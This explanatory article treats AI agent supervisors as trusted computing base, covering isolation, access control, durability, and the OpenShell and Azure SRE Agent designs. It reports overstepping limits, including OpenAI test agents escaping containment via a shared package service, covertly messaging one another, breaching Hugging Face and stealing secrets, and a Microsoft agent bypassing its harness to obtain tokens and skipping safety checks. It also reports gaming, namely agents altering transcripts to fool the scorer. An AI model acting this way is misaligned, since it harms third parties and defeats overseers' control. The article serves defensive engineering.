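# The agent supervisor as part of the trusted computing base: isolation, access control and durability of the control plane

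## What a trusted computing base is and why a supervisor belongs to it

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions, such as running a command or editing a file, and sees the result of each before choosing the next. Operators usually confine the agent and its tools to a restricted environment called a sandbox, because the model may make mistakes and the text it reads, such as a web page or a bug report, may contain instructions that an attacker planted. To be useful, the agent still needs packages, issue trackers and cloud services outside the sandbox, so another component, the supervisor, decides which of its requests may go out. The supervisor also uses passwords and tokens on the agent's behalf and records what the agent did. The control plane consists of the supervisor and the services and stores through which people configure, approve and inspect agents.

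An agent supervisor belongs to what computer security calls the trusted computing base (TCB), which is all the hardware and software whose failure or compromise can break a system's security policy. The policy defines who may do what. Most published designs for agent supervisors date from 2026, and most are preprints without peer review or documents by the developers themselves. The designs draw on ideas that go back to 1972.

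### One connection request

Suppose an operator asks a coding agent to fix a failing test in a payment library. The fix needs a package that the sandbox lacks, so the agent asks to connect to the company's package registry. The only route out of the sandbox leads to the supervisor.

The supervisor identifies the agent and looks up its rule, which allows it to connect only to the registry. It checks that nobody has revoked the grant behind the rule and that any approval the rule requires is in place. It then records the request and the decision, attaches the registry token (which never enters the sandbox) and opens the connection. When the transfer ends, it records the outcome. The control plane also includes a console where the operator edits the rule, a queue of requests awaiting approval and a page for reading the records.

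The supervisor works with two kinds of stored data. Policy state is the rules, grants, revocations, approvals and keys that its decisions depend on. Audit state is the records of requests, decisions and effects that other people can use to reconstruct what happened.

### The reference monitor and the membership test

In 1972 a panel working for the US Air Force faced a similar problem with people instead of agents. The Air Force wanted users with different security clearances to share one computer, and the panel assumed that one of them would be malicious and able to run any program. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972) proposed a reference monitor, which checks every attempt by a program to use data, a device or another program against a list of what the program's user may do. The list can be a matrix with a row for each user or program, a column for each thing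 they want to use, and the permitted operations in the cells. In the example above, the coding agent has a row, the registry has a column, and the cell where they meet contains "connect".

Anderson required such a mechanism to be tamper-proof, always invoked, and small enough to analyse and test completely. He counted any programs exempt from its checks as part of the security apparatus, so they too had to be tamper-proof and small. GCOS III, an operating system of the time, failed on this point. The hardware kept each user's program inside its own memory, but most of the operating system ran with that check switched off. The operating system therefore had to count as the mechanism, and its 200,000 to 300,000 instructions were too many to analyse completely. An agent supervisor is similarly exempt from the sandbox restrictions it applies to the agent. It holds the credentials and reaches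 the network directly.

The term "trusted computing base" came a few years later. Nibaldi (1979), in *Specification of a Trusted Computing Base (TCB)*, used it for all of an operating system's access control mechanisms, though some accounts credit the term to Rushby (1981), in *Design and Verification of Secure Systems*. For Rushby, the base consisted of the operating system's kernel and the trusted processes, which are allowed to break the access rules. He also proposed treating a secure system as a distributed one, whose security comes partly from the physical separation of its components and partly from trusted functions inside some of them. A sandbox with a supervisor outside it follows that pattern.

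The US Department of Defense's 1985 evaluation criteria, known as the Orange Book, extended the definition to all the hardware, firmware and software that together enforce a policy. The Orange Book added that enforcement also depends on the correct input of the policy's parameters. This matters for agents because the operator's rule about the registry is such a parameter, and flawless code will still enforce the rule if it is wrong. *Authentication in Distributed Systems* (Lampson et al., 1992) defined the trusted computing base more briefly as the small amount of hardware and software that security depends on, as distinct from the much larger amount that can misbehave without affecting security.

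Under their version, a component belongs to the TCB if the policy could break when that component fails or an attacker takes it over. Membership therefore depends on the policy. A web server may lie outside the TCB of the operating system it runs on and still belong to the TCB of the web application whose users it keeps apart. A component can also belong to the TCB without anyone having meant to trust it, as OpenAI learned in July 2026, when the isolation of its agents turned out to depend on a shared package service.

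### Four faults

Suppose the policy allows the coding agent to connect only to the registry and requires a record of every connection. Four things can go wrong.

Suppose someone changes the rule from "the registry" to "any host". The supervisor's code is intact and works as its developers intended. It still checks every request, and its log is accurate. But a planted instruction can now make the agent send the payment library's source code anywhere, and the supervisor will allow it.

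Deleting a record doesn't change how the supervisor decides the next request, but it can hinder a later investigation. Suppose the agent uploads a package to the registry, as its rule allows, and the package contains customer data. If somebody then deletes the record of the upload, the operator can no longer establish which agent sent the data or who approved it, and may never learn that there was anything to investigate.

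The third fault can occur without an attacker. The operator hears that the registry token has leaked and revokes the agent's grant, and the console confirms the change. A minute later, the power fails. Operating systems commonly hold newly written data in memory for a while before moving it to disk, and the revocation is lost because it had not yet reached the disk. After the restart, the supervisor loads the old file, in which the grant is valid, and allows the next request. The error can't be detected from the file alone, because the file is well formed and any signature on it still verifies.

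Programs guard against this with `fsync`, a system call that forces a file's data to disk and reports success only when the storage device has confirmed the write. A supervisor should call it before confirming the revocation to the operator. Durability means that a change, once acknowledged, survives crashes, power loss and restarts. The acknowledgement matters because the operator relies on it. If the console had shown an error, the operator would have tried again or cut the network cable instead of going on to other work.

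Finally, something wipes the sandbox, deleting the half-finished repair, the installed packages and the test output. The operator starts a new sandbox from the code repository and the agent begins again, losing some computing time and perhaps an hour. Both parts of the policy still hold, but only if the records are stored outside the sandbox, since the wipe would otherwise delete that evidence too. This applies only to the sandbox's contents. The barrier around them, which is whatever stops the agent's tools from opening their own connections, belongs to the TCB because a hole in it would let traffic bypass the supervisor.

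A supervisor that loses policy state can no longer reliably prevent forbidden actions, and one that loses audit state can no longer provide a reliable account of what the agent did. Some records belong to both kinds of state. For example, if an operator approves a single connection, the supervisor has to record that the agent has used the approval. This record looks like a log entry, but it is also policy state because the supervisor's next decision depends on it.

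Policy state and the log of decisions also need different treatment when a supervisor runs as several copies. *Faramesh* (Fatmi, 2026), a design for a control plane that must authorise each agent action before it runs, requires strong consistency for policy state within each customer organisation. All copies must use the same policy version when they decide, because otherwise the same request could succeed at one copy and fail at another. *Faramesh* requires the log to be append-only and to preserve the order of cause and effect, but not to have a single global order across customers.

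### Isolation, access control and durability

These faults call for three groups of requirements. Isolation keeps the agent, and any attacker who has taken over its sandbox, away from the supervisor's code, memory and stores. Access control governs the people and programs with legitimate access to the control plane, because anyone with a valid login could widen the rule or delete the record, just as an intruder could. Durability keeps revocations from being lost. None of these can substitute for another. A supervisor on a separate machine will still enforce a rule that a careless administrator has widened, and a strict login policy will not recover a revocation that was never written to disk.

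Anderson treated isolation, access control and durability unevenly. His requirement that the reference monitor be tamper-proof corresponds to isolation. He took user identification, physical security and protected communications as given, outside the concept. He also assumed that hardware works properly or tolerates faults, and noted that hardware problems on large shared systems had had little effect on security apart from a few isolated incidents. That may have been fair for a machine whose access lists seldom changed. But a supervisor may issue and withdraw grants all day, so restarting it from a slightly older state is more likely to restore a grant that someone withdrew for good reason.

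| | Supervisor | Sandbox |
|---|---|---|
| Who may write | Authorised operators change policy state; the supervisor appends records; the agent can write to neither | The agent and its tools, freely |
| What must survive a crash | Every acknowledged change to rules, grants, revocations, approvals and keys, and the records of past actions | Nothing; finished work goes to a repository outside |
| What the operator may discard | Cached decisions and open connections | All files, processes and installed packages |
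| What happens when it is unavailable | The agent cannot act outside its sandbox | The task stops and the operator starts a new sandbox |

The supervisor has to fail closed, which means the system refuses an action when the mechanism that should check or record it is unavailable. In *Agent Operating Systems (AOS)*, a reference architecture for running agents on top of Linux or Windows, Sharma and Shah (2026) deny actions with outside effects when either the policy engine or the store for audit records is down. Fatmi reports that his prototype refused or deferred the action in all 200 of his tests with timeouts and an emergency stop. Failing closed makes the system less available. Under Sharma and Shah's rule, a full log disk halts every agent that depends on it, so an attacker who cannot get past the supervisor may still be able to stop the agents' work.

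### What three agent designs count as trusted

Sharma and Shah, Fatmi, and Zheng and Yang (2026) all state what lies inside and outside their TCB. In *CONTINUITY*, Zheng and Yang study what happens when an action passes through several security controls in turn and one of them drops or alters information the next one depends on. All three papers are preprints. Fatmi is affiliated with Faramesh Labs, and Zheng and Yang founded the company ZAST.AI.

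| Design | Inside the TCB | Outside the TCB |
|---|---|---|
| Agent Operating Systems (Sharma and Shah) | Policy engine, permission checks, the layer that passes on tool calls, sandbox controls, audit subsystem, state management | Language models, retrieval models, summarisers, heuristic classifiers |
| Faramesh (Fatmi) | The program that puts requests into a standard form, decision engine, append-only decision log | Agent frameworks, language models, tool implementations, privileged human operators |
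| CONTINUITY (Zheng and Yang) | Deployment policy, component roles, current policy state, verifier, permit issuer, revocations, ledger of used permits, the components that carry out actions, keys and their management | The language model that plans the actions |

All three leave the language model outside the TCB and treat its output as a proposal. None of the lists names the operating system or the hardware under the supervisor, though the Orange Book's definition would include both. Zheng and Yang do state their assumption that an attacker cannot get past all of the operating system's isolation around the TCB. Designs with hardware isolation are meant to rely on a weaker assumption.

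Fatmi's list is the shortest, and the membership test adds several items to it. He defines the decision as a function, Eval(A, P, S), where A is the action in standard form, P is the policy and S is the state of the system. The function returns permit, defer or deny. Anyone who can alter P or S can make a correct engine return a wrong decision, so the stores that hold them belong in the trusted computing base. Human approvals are part of S. In Faramesh, an approval changes the state and the engine then decides again, rather than the approval releasing the action directly.

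The component that executes the action also belongs in the TCB, because the policy holds only to the extent that this component enforces it. Faramesh issues a signed permit for each approved action, and the executor must reject any request that lacks one. Fatmi places tool implementations outside the TCB but assumes that execution endpoints obey the decisions. In his single-machine benchmark, none of 10,000 direct calls to a tool succeeded. With no bypass attempts under way, he reports a coverage of 0.9993, which by his formula means that about 7 in 10,000 execution attempts ran without a valid permit. He attributes these to faults and malformed requests that the test program injected.

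In Fatmi's simplest deployment, the agent and the decision engine share a trust domain, and typically a process or a host. Fatmi maintains that it gives the same guarantees as a distributed deployment. But if the two share a process, an attacker who gains control of the agent's code can reach the engine's memory, and Anderson's first requirement fails. The agent framework is then inside the TCB, whether or not the list includes it.

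Zheng and Yang come closest to running the membership test as an experiment. They built 32 kinds of fault into four settings (email, payments, software deployment and delegation between agents), which makes 128 combinations, and generated 2,560 attacks from them. No language model took part: each attack began with the malicious action already proposed. With every check active, no attack had a harmful effect. The authors then removed one check at a time and counted how many of the 128 combinations became harmful again:

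| Missing check | Combinations that became harmful |
|---|---|
| A path to the outside bypasses the mechanism | 24 |
| No authentication of the original grant | 16 |
| No protection against reuse of a permit | 8 |
| No second look at revocations just before the action | 4 |
| No check that authority never grows along the way | 0 |

The last row shows a limit of the test. Other checks rejected the same attacks, and Zheng and Yang warn against concluding that the missing check is unnecessary. An operator who tests failures one at a time can miss a component that matters only when another has also failed. Zheng and Yang also stress that they designed the faults themselves, so the counts don't estimate how often real attacks would succeed.

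Zheng and Yang's trusted core has 1,523 lines of Python, which is short enough for people to read in full, but their proofs cover the abstract model and not the code. They count the ledger of used permits as trusted, yet their prototype keeps it in memory, and their timings leave out durable storage. A restart would empty the ledger, so a permit that had not yet expired could be used again. They acknowledge that production use needs durable evidence.

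The classifier is the weak point in Sharma and Shah's architecture. They keep anything probabilistic outside the trusted computing base because they want enforcement to be deterministic, so that the same inputs always produce the same decision. But they allow some rules to depend on a classifier that labels data as sensitive or behaviour as abnormal. If it labels customer data as harmless, the engine will correctly apply the rule for harmless data and let the customer data out. By the membership test, the classifier therefore belongs in the trusted computing base for a policy about customer data.

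The designs differ most in how they treat people. Fatmi puts privileged human operators outside the TCB and does not try to limit the damage from misused privileges. "Outside" cannot mean here what Lampson and colleagues meant by it, since an operator who changes "the registry" to "any host" breaks the policy with one edit. His placement is better read as a limit on what he promises. Sharma and Shah put people on neither list, though they provide for approvals and, for high-impact actions, dual control, in which two people must agree. Zheng and Yang count the keys and their management as trusted without naming the people who manage them, and they concede that malicious configuration of a root authority, the issuer of the original grants, can void the guarantees. Anderson was stricter in 1972. He required everyone who designed a secure query system on the software of the day, or maintained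 the operating system beneath it, to hold a clearance and be highly reliable. Taken literally, the membership test supports his view. Any operator who can change policy state alone is part of the TCB until the control plane requires a second person for the change.

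## The July 2026 OpenAI incident: isolation that depended on a shared package service

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The agents had no direct internet access. They got out through an internal package service, which OpenAI ran so that agents could install software without contacting outside hosts themselves.

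Two accounts of the incident appeared in August 2026. OpenAI's technical report covers the whole episode. The second, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), focuses on the agents' conduct between 7 and 13 July. For this investigation, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and the AI safety group Redwood Research sent three researchers to OpenAI's offices.

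### The evaluation

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can turn a known software vulnerability into a working attack. OpenAI ran it without the classifiers that block dangerous requests in its products, to measure the models' maximum capability. Two models took part in the intrusion. One was GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI also sells. The other, an internal research model trained for persistence, did most of the damage.

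Many of the tasks may have had no solution. Of the 898 tasks, 198 were tasks that no model had solved in OpenAI's tests, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with one another were among these 198. OpenAI describes the intrusion as a search for the answers, but Wijk and colleagues think the agents were mainly trying to learn how the automated scorer worked so that they could get a passing score on tasks they believed impossible.

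Ordinary deployments differ from this evaluation in several ways. When OpenAI repeated it with the instructions and surrounding software of Codex, its coding product, the models' tendency to attack infrastructure outside the task fell to less than 1% of the earlier level. OpenAI calls these experiments preliminary. The incident is therefore weak evidence of how often deployed agents will attack their surroundings, but better evidence of what can happen to the containment when one does.

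### From a message board to Hugging Face

Each run had its own container, an isolated environment for programs. Some workloads could read web pages through a controlled cache, while others had no internet access. The containers got software packages from internal services such as Artifactory, a JFrog product that OpenAI hosted itself. Artifactory could contact outside hosts on the containers' behalf, and many workloads logged in to it with the same credential.

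Agents first wrote a file to Artifactory on 20 April. On 12 May one of them left a note there asking for a file that its task lacked, and other agents began leaving notes too. By 26 May agents had also reached the internet through Artifactory. An internal team noticed the notes and the forbidden internet access around that time.

On 26 June, agents in an ExploitGym run obtained administrator rights over Artifactory. A security monitoring tool raised an alert the next day, and responders traced the activity to the evaluation. They saw that agents were using Artifactory as a message board and as a route to other systems, but the on-call staff advised that the run did not have to stop. The run continued until the agents' traffic made Artifactory unavailable late on 4 July. Responders then discovered the administrator-level compromise and took the service offline. They removed the shared credential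 from new workloads and blocked the vulnerable paths that they knew of before bringing up a rebuilt instance on 6 July. Cyber evaluations resumed on 7 July.

Agents were back on the internet less than two days after the rebuild. They also started a new message board, where about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files by 13 July, according to Wijk and colleagues. On 9 July one agent took control of the virtual machine that hosted its sandbox and tried to open its own connection to the internet. OpenAI's network controls blocked the attempt, and the agent reached the internet through Artifactory instead.

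The next day an agent found 14 Hugging Face users' credentials in a public dataset and posted them to the board. Between 11 and 13 July, agents combined exposed credentials with flaws in Hugging Face's systems to run code on 41 of its production dataset workers and download four private code repositories. About 700 agents took part.

Hugging Face cut off the access on 13 July and disclosed the intrusion on 16 July. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, but only as a customer asking whether its own data was affected. On 19 July, OpenAI's monitoring tool raised another alert, about unusual activity by Artifactory's accounts. By 20 July OpenAI had connected that activity to Hugging Face's disclosure, and it made the connection public on 21 July.

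### What belonged to the trusted computing base

The evaluation's policy barred the agents from reaching the internet and from communicating with one another. Taking over Artifactory was enough to break the internet rule, so Artifactory belonged to the TCB under the membership test. The refused connection of 9 July shows this, because the network controls worked and the policy still failed. Artifactory was exempt from the ban on outside connections, much as the operating system in Anderson's example was exempt from the memory check. It was also a general-purpose product with old interfaces, and the agents could write to it.

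The agents broke the rule against communication without exploiting a vulnerability. Wijk and colleagues note that Artifactory was not explicitly designed to keep its users' activity separate, and that the permissions needed to install packages were enough to post messages. Patching could not have fixed this, so OpenAI would have had to give each run its own instance or otherwise hide each agent's activity from the others.

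The rebuild of 6 July had a similar weakness. It put a clean copy of Artifactory back in the same position, so the isolation still depended on the service having no other flaws, and agents soon found some.

On 19 July the damage spread to OpenAI's own control plane, in activity that OpenAI treats as separate from the attack on Hugging Face. Agents moved from Artifactory to the machine it ran on, then became administrators of that machine's cluster. They read 956 secrets from the company's secrets store, including credentials for the sensors of its monitoring tool. A component's compromise domain is everything an attacker controls after taking over that component, and Artifactory's included much of what OpenAI needed to monitor and contain the agents. The same day, agents running on a different model used key material that earlier agents had left in Artifactory to regain administrator rights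 over it. Anyone with the signing key could issue new administrator credentials, so deleting the agents' accounts would not have shut them out.

Whether the monitoring belonged to the TCB depends on the policy. A failed monitor does not open a route to the internet, but if the operator relies on it to notice a breach and stop the agents, it is part of the enforcement. It then has to cover every workload, for the same reason that a reference monitor has to check every access. OpenAI had monitored the reasoning that its models write out before acting, mainly when staff used the models for coding and less in research workloads. Campus Technology's *OpenAI Pumps Brakes on Frontier AI Training After Hugging Face Breach* (2026) reports that the company's earlier monitoring did not cover every training and inference workload that used tools.

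OpenAI estimates, with hindsight, that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach of Hugging Face. It is unclear what the team would have done, because people received the alert of 27 June and let the evaluation continue. If a policy relies on human responders, the TCB also includes their authority and instructions.

### Which records could be trusted

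Investigators reconstructed the incident from OpenAI's transcripts of the agents' reasoning and actions and from Artifactory's storage, which OpenAI had preserved when it took the service down on 5 July. OpenAI gave Wijk and colleagues about 1,300 transcripts and a copy of the main message board. The board showed how the agents had divided up the work, but it may have been incomplete because the agents had written it themselves on a service they partly controlled.

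Hugging Face's records helped to establish who was responsible. On 20 July OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among files that agents had stored in an account at a third company. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials during its own response. Its investigation had also found the same storage account and the address of OpenAI's Artifactory service. The two companies had found matching details in separate systems, although the published description of this exchange comes from OpenAI.

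Some agents looked into altering the records of their own actions to mislead the scorer, and Wijk and colleagues found small alterations in about 7% of the transcripts they examined. OpenAI states that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders or monitors ultimately see. The two statements are hard to reconcile, though they may differ on what counts as affecting a log. Keeping a log out of an agent's reach protects the entries already in it, but it does not stop a compromised sandbox from supplying false ones.

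A record made by the system that receives a request doesn't have this weakness, unless the agent has taken over that system too. An executive of the security company Mitiga made this argument in autumn 2026 in TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, treating an agent's account of itself as a claim and the receiving system's log as evidence. The executive added that agents have weakened their own monitors in the past.

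The independent investigation had limits. Its three authors spent six days on site, and OpenAI could redact non-public information, though they write that the redactions removed nothing important to their conclusions except where noted. The transcripts were so long that the authors delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. The investigation did not cover the events of 19 July or the quality of OpenAI's response. Readers depend on OpenAI's own report for those, and CrowdStrike, a security company advising OpenAI, helped validate some of that report's key findings.

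### Repairs and official guidance

OpenAI stopped the evaluation, blocked new runs and eventually removed Artifactory from the research environment. Its August report also sets out longer-term repairs, some still in progress. On 16 October 2026 the US government's standards institute (NIST), signals intelligence agency (NSA) and civilian cybersecurity agency (CISA) jointly issued *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), voluntary guidance for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents. "Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's term for AI. The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* gives further details of the guidance on monitoring, shutdown and restarts.

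These measures bear on the control plane:

| Part of the control plane | OpenAI's repairs | The agencies' practices |
|---|---|---|
| Routes out of the sandbox | Approved destinations only; at most a web cache for high-risk workloads; separate network controls at the sandbox and the cluster | A strict list of permitted destinations where possible; a monitored gateway for any access that agents need |
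| Shared services | Isolate, restrict or replace services that agents can reach | Single-use infrastructure where possible; communication between agents only through intended channels |
| Monitoring | Extend reasoning monitors to all workloads with tools; add sensors on host machines; watch control-plane activity | Test monitors with people and AI systems; plan for shutdown if a monitor fails or someone tampers with it |
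| Stopping and restarting | Pause the activity if staff cannot rule out a real problem within 30 minutes of a severe alert; decide who may approve restoration | Build ways to block or terminate agents quickly; check monitors, logging, network limits and shutdown mechanisms before a restart |

Other repairs, such as rewarding models for honesty during training, aim at the agent's behaviour and don't change the control plane. Of the repairs in the table, the treatment of shared services responds most directly to the July incident, together with a further measure that stops workloads and compromised services from changing their own network boundaries. OpenAI now assumes that an attacker may compromise any single service or machine, and it wants the remaining layers to hold if that happens. The 30-minute rule addresses the 27 June decision by making a pause the default when staff are unsure.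 OpenAI is also working on a mechanism that would end an evaluation automatically if nobody answers the alert, which would bring the system closer to failing closed.

In a separate post on the security of its research environments, OpenAI says that these changes came at great cost and delayed its research, and that it paused some work with its most capable models immediately after the incident.

The repair plan covers the control plane's own data in less detail. It includes no specific measure to keep audit records from being altered, preserve revocations through a crash or require a second person for a change to a network rule. The agencies do ask organisations to collect and retain evidence, and to check that logging works before they restart agents. NIST also plans to examine how logging and forensic evidence should change for AI incidents, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response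 Road Map*.

A check before restarting would not necessarily have prevented the July breach. When evaluations resumed on 7 July, the direct network limits would probably have passed a test, since they still blocked a connection two days later. The agencies' advice to attack one's own controls before deployment, on the expectation that agents will frequently find and exploit weaknesses, addresses the problem more directly. However, testers would first have had to recognise Artifactory as part of the TCB to include it among the controls they attacked.

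The guidance defines a control incident as significant uninstructed actions by agents that compromise an operator's controls. If an attacker's planted text directs the agent, the agencies treat the action as instructed, so it falls outside the definition. An operator of a deployed coding agent has to prepare for both cases, and the same supervisor has to contain them.

The Mitiga executive, whose company sells security services, objects that the guidance lists the model, its surrounding software, the host and the network as layers to monitor but omits identities and access tokens. The incident gives this objection some support, because the alert that led OpenAI to the intrusion on 19 July concerned identity-related calls by Artifactory's accounts.

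## NVIDIA OpenShell and Microsoft's split runtime: a supervisor outside the sandbox

Two agent systems from 2026 keep real access tokens out of the sandbox where the agent's code runs. The chip maker NVIDIA publishes OpenShell, an open-source runtime that can confine existing agents such as Claude Code and Codex. Microsoft rebuilt Azure SRE Agent, which investigates and repairs faults in cloud services, after a series of mishaps with its first design. Both systems put the component that decides on requests outside the sandbox. They differ in whether they keep the agent's reasoning inside it. Most of the evidence about both systems comes from their developers.

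### OpenShell's parts

*Airlock* (Abdollahi, Al Sadi and colleagues, 2026), a preprint from Imperial College London and Microsoft, describes four main components of OpenShell. Users deal only with the gateway, where they create agents and supply policies and credentials. For each agent, the gateway starts a supervisor, which decides on network requests while the agent runs. The agent runs in a sandbox with a broker, a small, unprivileged process that starts the agent and forwards its requests.

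The compute driver deploys the sandbox and the supervisor separately, for example in two containers, and blocks all of the sandbox's network paths except the channel to the supervisor.

NVIDIA's *How OpenShell Works* documents an earlier design in which a supervisor ran inside each sandbox and started the agent as a restricted child process. An agent that broke those restrictions would have been in the same sandbox as the supervisor and the credentials the supervisor had received from the gateway. The supervisor now runs outside, so an agent has to escape the sandbox before it can reach the supervisor or its credentials.

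How hard that is depends on the compute driver. NVIDIA's *Sandbox Compute Drivers* lists Docker, Podman, Kubernetes and microVMs (stripped-down virtual machines). Containers normally share the host machine's kernel, so a single kernel flaw could expose both the sandbox and a supervisor in a neighbouring container. A microVM has its own kernel, and an attacker who takes over that kernel still has to get through the virtualisation layer.

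### One request through OpenShell

Suppose the coding agent again needs a package from the company's registry. When it tries to open a connection, the broker intercepts the attempt using seccomp, a Linux feature that filters a program's requests to the kernel. The broker forwards the request to the supervisor, which compares the destination with the network policy. The supervisor can also check the operation. NVIDIA's product page, *OpenShell*, gives the example of allowing a read and blocking a write through the same interface. If the request passes, the supervisor opens the connection itself and relays the data in both directions.

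The supervisor also adds the registry token, a step called credential injection. In the version that Abdollahi and colleagues adapted, the agent uses a fake token, which the supervisor replaces with the real one in requests to approved destinations. NVIDIA's supervisor makes the replacement only after checking both the network access and the right to use that credential.

An attacker who tricks the agent into revealing its token therefore can't use it elsewhere. But the agent can still misuse the registry in any way the policy allows, because the supervisor will attach the real token to those requests too. Abdollahi and colleagues add that a service may leak the real token into the sandbox by repeating it in a response.

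### What OpenShell trusts and what the agent can change

The gateway, the supervisor and the compute driver all belong to the TCB under the membership test. The gateway stores the policy, the supervisor applies it, and the driver sets up the sandbox's isolation.

Whether the broker is part of the TCB depends on the policy. An agent that takes over the broker can invent network requests, but the supervisor still checks them and the fence leaves no other route, so the broker is outside the TCB for the network policy. The broker does have to be trusted for the file policy. It restricts the agent's file access with Landlock, another Linux feature, and Abdollahi and colleagues point out that these rules cannot bind the broker itself.

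The agent can write to folders and outside services where the policy allows it. OpenShell fixes the file and process rules when it creates a sandbox, so an operator has to create a new sandbox to withdraw write access to a folder. Operators can change the network rules while the agent is running.

The agent can't edit the policy directly, but it may be able to influence the people or programs that do. Salesforce has connected OpenShell to Slack so that users can approve or reject requests for more permissions, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NVIDIA Launches Open Platform to Secure Autonomous AI Agents*. An AI reviewer can also judge proposed changes. OpenShell backs up the reviewer with a policy prover, which uses formal logic to check whether the proposed permissions stay within the operator's limits.

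NVIDIA tested this arrangement by having agents try to obtain write access to a protected code repository, in ten 30-minute sessions and two two-hour sessions. Biometric Update's *Nvidia adds identity and delegated authority controls for AI agents* reports that the AI reviewer made 416 decisions and wrongly approved one malformed proposal that included write access. OpenShell rejected the resulting policy before it took effect, and no agent wrote to the repository. The result supports having a second check behind the reviewer, though the reviewer made only one mistake for that check to catch. It is not evidence about whether an agent could break out of the sandbox.

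Version 0.1.6 of OpenShell, dated 27 October 2026, prevents gateways from starting unless the operator has configured authentication, according to Agent Security Index's directory entry *NVIDIA OpenShell*. Earlier versions apparently allowed a gateway to run without it, so anyone who could reach such a gateway might have been able to change an agent's rules.

The other one concerns lost contact with the gateway. NVIDIA explains that in the earlier design, a supervisor that failed to fetch new settings from the gateway kept the last ones that worked. This keeps agents running when the gateway is down. But if an operator revokes a grant and the supervisor can't fetch the change, the agent keeps the grant until contact returns, even though the gateway has safely stored the revocation.

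### Microsoft's split runtime

The first version of Azure SRE Agent ran everything on one machine, including the code that the model wrote, its tools, its credentials and the harness. The harness is the program that runs the agent's reasoning loop, enforces policy and fetches credentials. Microsoft describes four failures of its agent, none of which involved an attacker.

In one of them, the agent had to interpret a screenshot attached to an alert but had no tool for reading images. It found a free text-recognition service on the public internet, uploaded the image and read the returned text. The screenshot was a test image, but the agent could have sent customer data to the same unvetted service. Its instructions prohibited this, but the network didn't block it.

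In another, the agent's short-lived GitHub token expired during an early test. The agent read the harness's source code, rebuilt the login procedure and asked a researcher to complete the login. It then saved the new tokens to its own filesystem. The harness was supposed to control the agent's access, but the agent could take over that role because it could read the harness's files. Microsoft concluded that better checks inside the same environment would not have helped, because the agent could inspect, change or stop them.

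The new design runs reasoning and orchestration in a trusted runtime, and the model's code and its tools in a separate microVM for each agent. A narrow interface connects the two. Inside the microVM, the agent can install packages and start any process. The machinery for policy, provisioning and credentials isn't on the microVM's filesystem, and the microVM can connect only to destinations that a boundary outside it allows. The agent could still try to upload the screenshot, but the connection would fail.

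When tools inside the microVM need to log in to a service, they ask for credentials in the usual way but get a handle, which only a proxy outside the microVM can exchange for a real credential. Each handle works only once, for one tool call, one destination and one operation. For example, a handle for pushing one branch of code to one repository cannot open another repository or change the first one's settings. This is stricter than a fake token that works for as long as the policy allows the destination. The proxy must therefore remember which handles the agent has used. This record is policy state, and Microsoft does not explain how it survives a restart.

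Handles protect the credentials the platform supplies, but a secret can also arrive as ordinary data. In a third failure, the agent came across a credential a customer had left in a code repository, repeated it in its report and stored it in memory, along with a reminder not to use it. Microsoft is piloting a filter that removes secrets from tool output before the model sees them.

In the fourth failure, the agent used a valid credential and a permitted route. It had been instructed to run five safety checks before deallocating a virtual machine (releasing its computing resources). The logging service became unavailable after the third check, and the agent went ahead because the case resembled an earlier one in which deallocation had been safe. It should have failed closed. For now, Microsoft requires human approval for every change and blocks deletions while it develops a separate guard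 that would let low-risk changes through.

Microsoft has continued to find gaps. One, which it has since closed, let the agent carry out a blocked action through another execution channel that bypassed the checks. Anderson's requirement that a reference monitor check every access also applies here, because moving a check out of the agent's reach doesn't guarantee that every action passes through it.

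### Where the two designs differ

| | OpenShell | Azure SRE Agent |
|---|---|---|
| Where the reasoning loop runs | In the sandbox, with the tools | In the trusted runtime, outside the microVM |
| Who holds real credentials | The supervisor | The machinery outside the microVM; a proxy adds them to requests |
| What the sandbox holds instead | A fake token, in the adapted version | A handle for a single use |
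| Whether policy files share the agent's filesystem | No, though a copy of the file rules goes to the broker | No |
| Boundary around the agent's code | Depends on the compute driver | A microVM for each agent |

Altering the copy of the file rules in OpenShell's sandbox would have limited effect. In the adapted version, the supervisor sends the rules to the broker, which applies them before starting the agent. An agent that altered the copy afterwards would not change the supervisor's network policy or the original rules at the gateway.

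Where the reasoning loop runs has larger consequences. OpenShell can treat the whole agent program as hostile, so operators can run other companies' agents without checking their code. In Microsoft's design, the program that runs the loop is part of the TCB, and it has to handle text from web pages, logs and tool output, some of which an attacker may have written. A fault in that handling would expose the trusted side directly. In return, code in the microVM cannot tamper with the loop, whereas in OpenShell a malicious package could alter the agent that installed it.

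Both designs still treat the model's decisions as proposals. Running the reasoning in a trusted runtime protects the program from interference but does not make the model's choices reliable, as the deallocated machine showed.

### What survives a compromise

NVIDIA's *Security And Governance Model* describes which protections remain as an attacker takes over successive layers. It is part of a reference design for a secure workspace, a virtual machine where a company's developers run their agents. The first phase of the design is the managed workspace itself, and the second adds OpenShell or a similar runtime, along with signed policies.

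| What the attacker controls | What remains in the managed workspace | What the second phase adds |
|---|---|---|
| The agent, for example through planted text | A list of permitted destinations; human review of writes; the audit log | Connections blocked by default in the sandbox; a credential proxy; a policy check on each call |
| The agent's process, without administrator rights | Process limits; the list of permitted destinations | Limits on processes and system calls; secrets still held by the proxy |
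| The workspace's operating system | Detection of unusual traffic; a kill switch; a rebuild from a clean image; withdrawal of the user's login; comparison of logs across workspaces | Signed policies; secrets protected if the proxy runs in a suitable place; logs from outside the workspace |
| The host's virtualisation layer or control plane | Outside the design's scope | Outside the design's scope |

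Once the attacker controls the workspace's operating system, most of the remaining first-phase measures help the company notice the intrusion and recover. That row omits the list of permitted destinations, although NVIDIA enforces it at the platform's network boundary. The list should still work, as OpenAI's network controls did on 9 July when an agent took over the virtual machine hosting its sandbox.

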